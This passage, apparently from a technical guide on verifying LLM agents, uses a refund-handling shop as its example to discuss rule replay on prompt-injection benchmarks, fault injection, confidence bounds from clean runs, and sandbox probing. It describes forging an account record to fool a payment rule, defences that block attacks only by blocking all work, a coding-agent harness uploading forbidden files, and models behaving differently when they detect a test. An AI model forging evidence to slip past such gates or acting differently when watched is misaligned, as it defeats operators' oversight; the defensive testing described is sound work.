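- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- paying money;
- sending data out;
- changing a device or a setting.

Here is how often at least one rule fired.

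| Recorded runs | Number of runs | At least one rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 123 | 29.3% |
| Attacks in STAC | 483 | 71.8% |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, so a gate could have blocked that call. But a gate that interrupted 29% of harmless runs would be unusable in most organizations. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules only to select runs for human review.

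Much of the problem comes from the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so none of the runs contained an approval. A rule that requires one fires on every payment, legitimate or not. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In τ-bench, by contrast, customers clearly gave permission before a change in 52.5% of the recorded runs. Replay works best on recordings from the setting where the agent will run, so the shop should use its own traces.

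A more specific payment rule did better by firing only when the agent paid someone who had not appeared earlier in the account's records. On the banking tasks, this restriction cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The comparison included just 25 harmless banking runs.

Kekatos and colleagues attacked this rule by adding a line to the text the agent had read, naming the attacker and formatted like an account record. The rule then accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if the name came from the reply to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the other results didn't change. The two versions of the rule had given identical verdicts on the original recordings, so the shop has to add attacks to its traces to find this kind of weakness.

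### MetaAct's test for candidate rules

Replay can also help a developer decide which new rules to adopt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, had a model propose rules from an agent's failures in simulated tasks, such as science experiments and online shopping. They accepted a rule g only if it met three conditions on recorded runs:

cov(g) ≥ 0.30, eff(g) ≤ 0.15 and ok(g) ≤ 0.10.

For a rule g, cov(g) is the share of failed runs in which the rule blocks at least one action. The share of useful actions it blocks is eff(g), where a useful action is one that changed what the agent observed in a run that went reasonably well. The third measure, ok(g), is how often the rule blocks actions in fully successful runs. When a rule fails, the model receives examples of its mistakes and can try again, for up to three rounds.

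On Zhao and colleagues' held-out runs, harmful blocking was 6.5% for accepted rules and 23.1% for rejected ones. For the most severe cases, which they call catastrophic, the rates were 0.2% and 10.0%. Successful runs are essential to the method. In an early experiment, a model given only failures proposed a rule that wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs.

An average can still hide harm to a small group. Suppose the shop considers a rule that every refund must equal the price in the order record. In an invented history of the shop's runs, the rule catches a wrong payment in 40 of 100 failed runs and blocks 27 of 3,000 useful actions, or 0.9%. The rule passes comfortably, but the 27 actions it blocks are the only partial refunds the shop has ever made.

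Yu and colleagues counted refusals separately for each combination of rule and tool. This helped them find, during development, a rule that refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in runs that had completed their task, although the same condition worked well for another tool. The shop should also count refusals separately for full refunds, partial refunds and each payment method.

### Simulated customers and injected faults

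A recorded run can't show what the agent would do after a new rule blocks a call, because in the recording the call went through. To find out, the shop has to run the agent with the rule in place. A second model can play the customer while a script causes faults in copies of the shop's services.

| Injected fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The reply is cut off in the middle of `reason`. | The validator rejects it, and the model tries again. |
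| The customer says the headphones cost 45.00. | The gate refuses to pay more than 40.00. |
| A staff member refunds 15.00 after the agent has read the order. | The gate refuses to pay more than 25.00. |
| `get_policy` reports that it is busy every time. | The customer's case goes to a person by step 12. |
| The payment service pays 40.00 but never replies. | The gate blocks a second payment, and the case goes to a person with the payment record. |
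| The harness crashes before it delivers a decision. | The scheduled job escalates the case. |

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested a gate in simulated missions such as medical evacuations. A planner that had not been told the rules broke them in most missions without the gate and in none with it. The planner still found a permitted outcome in about four out of five cases where the gate refused something. The protection failed when the agent had tools that the gate didn't cover, or when an attacker could forge the evidence the gate relied on. The shop should include both situations in its own simulations.

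The shop should score these runs with code wherever it can, because the LLM judges' verdicts in Im's comparison often differed from people's on which runs had gone wrong. Recent models often identify a simulation as a possible test, so good behaviour there may not carry over to real customers.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the agent completes 300 simulated cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

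p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation for n clean runs is 3/n.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one run in the test fails, the number of runs the shop needs to reach the same 1% limit rises to 473.

The calculation applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. Suppose 2% of real customers paid partly with a gift card, and no test case did. The agent could fail all of those customers, for an overall failure rate of 2%, and still pass every test. Attackers make this worse because they look for cases that the test missed.

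The runs also have to be independent. Running 30 cases ten times each tests how consistent the agent is, but it covers only 30 situations. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given situation, the limit is 9.5%, not 1%. If the shop fixes a failure, it needs new cases for a fair estimate, because the developers already know what the agent has to pass in the original 300.

Defences with equal scores can also offer different guarantees. In an experiment in *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026), two defences each faced 360 attacks, none of which succeeded. If the attacks were independent, both defences would have the same statistical upper limit of 0.8% on the attack success rate. The first defence required a confirmation that only the platform could record, and restricted the arguments of each call. The second combined a warning in the prompt with a keyword filter. The agent completed all 20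 harmless tasks with the first defence and none with the second.

The agent proposed a forbidden action in 50% of the attacks on the first defence, and code blocked it every time. With the second defence, it proposed one in 23% of attacks, mostly without the details needed to carry it out. The second defence's zero success rate therefore depended on how that model reacted to the warning, and a different model might react differently. On two other benchmarks, 1.9% and 6.2% of attacks got past the second defence, though the higher figure comes from only 16 cases. The first defence let through 0.5% on one of these benchmarks, through a password change that it didn't cover. Yin spent seven rounds trying to defeat the prompt warning alone and failed, so its predicted weakness isn't fully established.

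In an extreme case of the same problem, Miculicich and colleagues found that when VeriGuard ended the whole task at any violation, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks either. A report of zero successful attacks should therefore include the number of legitimate tasks completed and an explanation of what stopped the attacks.

### Probing the sandbox

A mistake in a sandbox's configuration file may leave open a route the developer meant to close. Roy and Narang, in *AI Agent Governance*, recommend testing the limits. They write for Docker, which sells sandboxes, but the method works with any product. The developer blocks all outside connections, allows the ones the task needs, and then checks that a forbidden request fails at the boundary.

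For the refund agent, the probe can be a short script that runs inside the sandbox without a model. It tries to contact the payment service directly, change the log of tool results, submit a second output file and leave a program running after the time limit. Each attempt needs a control. A request to the payment service would fail if the address contained a typo, even if the sandbox did not block it, so the developer should confirm that the same request works from outside the sandbox.

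The probe should cover the harness as well as the model. Roy and Narang describe a July 2026 investigation of the coding agent Grok Build. A researcher planted fake passwords in a code repository and recorded the network traffic. The agent's harness was uploading the repository in the background, including files the researcher had told the model not to read. It had sent about 5.1 GiB by the time the recording stopped. According to the researcher, the uploads ended on July 13. No test of the model's behaviour would have revealed the uploads, because the model wasn't sending the files.

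### Which checks stay on

The shop can remove a check from production if work before release has shown that the check would always pass. It should keep any check whose result depends on the model, on outside data or on an assumption in a proof.

| Check | In production | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the workflow graph | Off, but repeated whenever the code changes | The graph stays the same during a run. |
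| Schema and evidence checks | On for every decision | The model can make a new mistake at any time, and these checks cost almost nothing. |
| Refund gate | On for every payment | The proof covers the gate's code, not the amounts that the model proposes. |
| Test that `share` is between 0 and 1 | On for every payment | The proof assumes it. |
| Step limit and default decision | On for every case | An outside service can fail at any time. |
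| LLM judge of the `reason` field | On for a random sample | It is slow and makes mistakes, but it can reveal a trend. |
| General rules that often fire on harmless runs | Record only | People can review the flagged runs without delaying customers. |

Some evidence also goes out of date. Richard and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when each piece of evidence expires and who is responsible for renewing it. If the shop replaces the refund agent's model, the proof of the gate still holds, but the shop needs new simulations. A change to the refund policy requires new rules, new proofs and another replay. A new tool affects every stage, because it may give the agent a way to send money that the gate doesn't cover. The provider may update the model without changing its name, so the shop should run a fixed set of simulated cases every day and investigate any change in the results.
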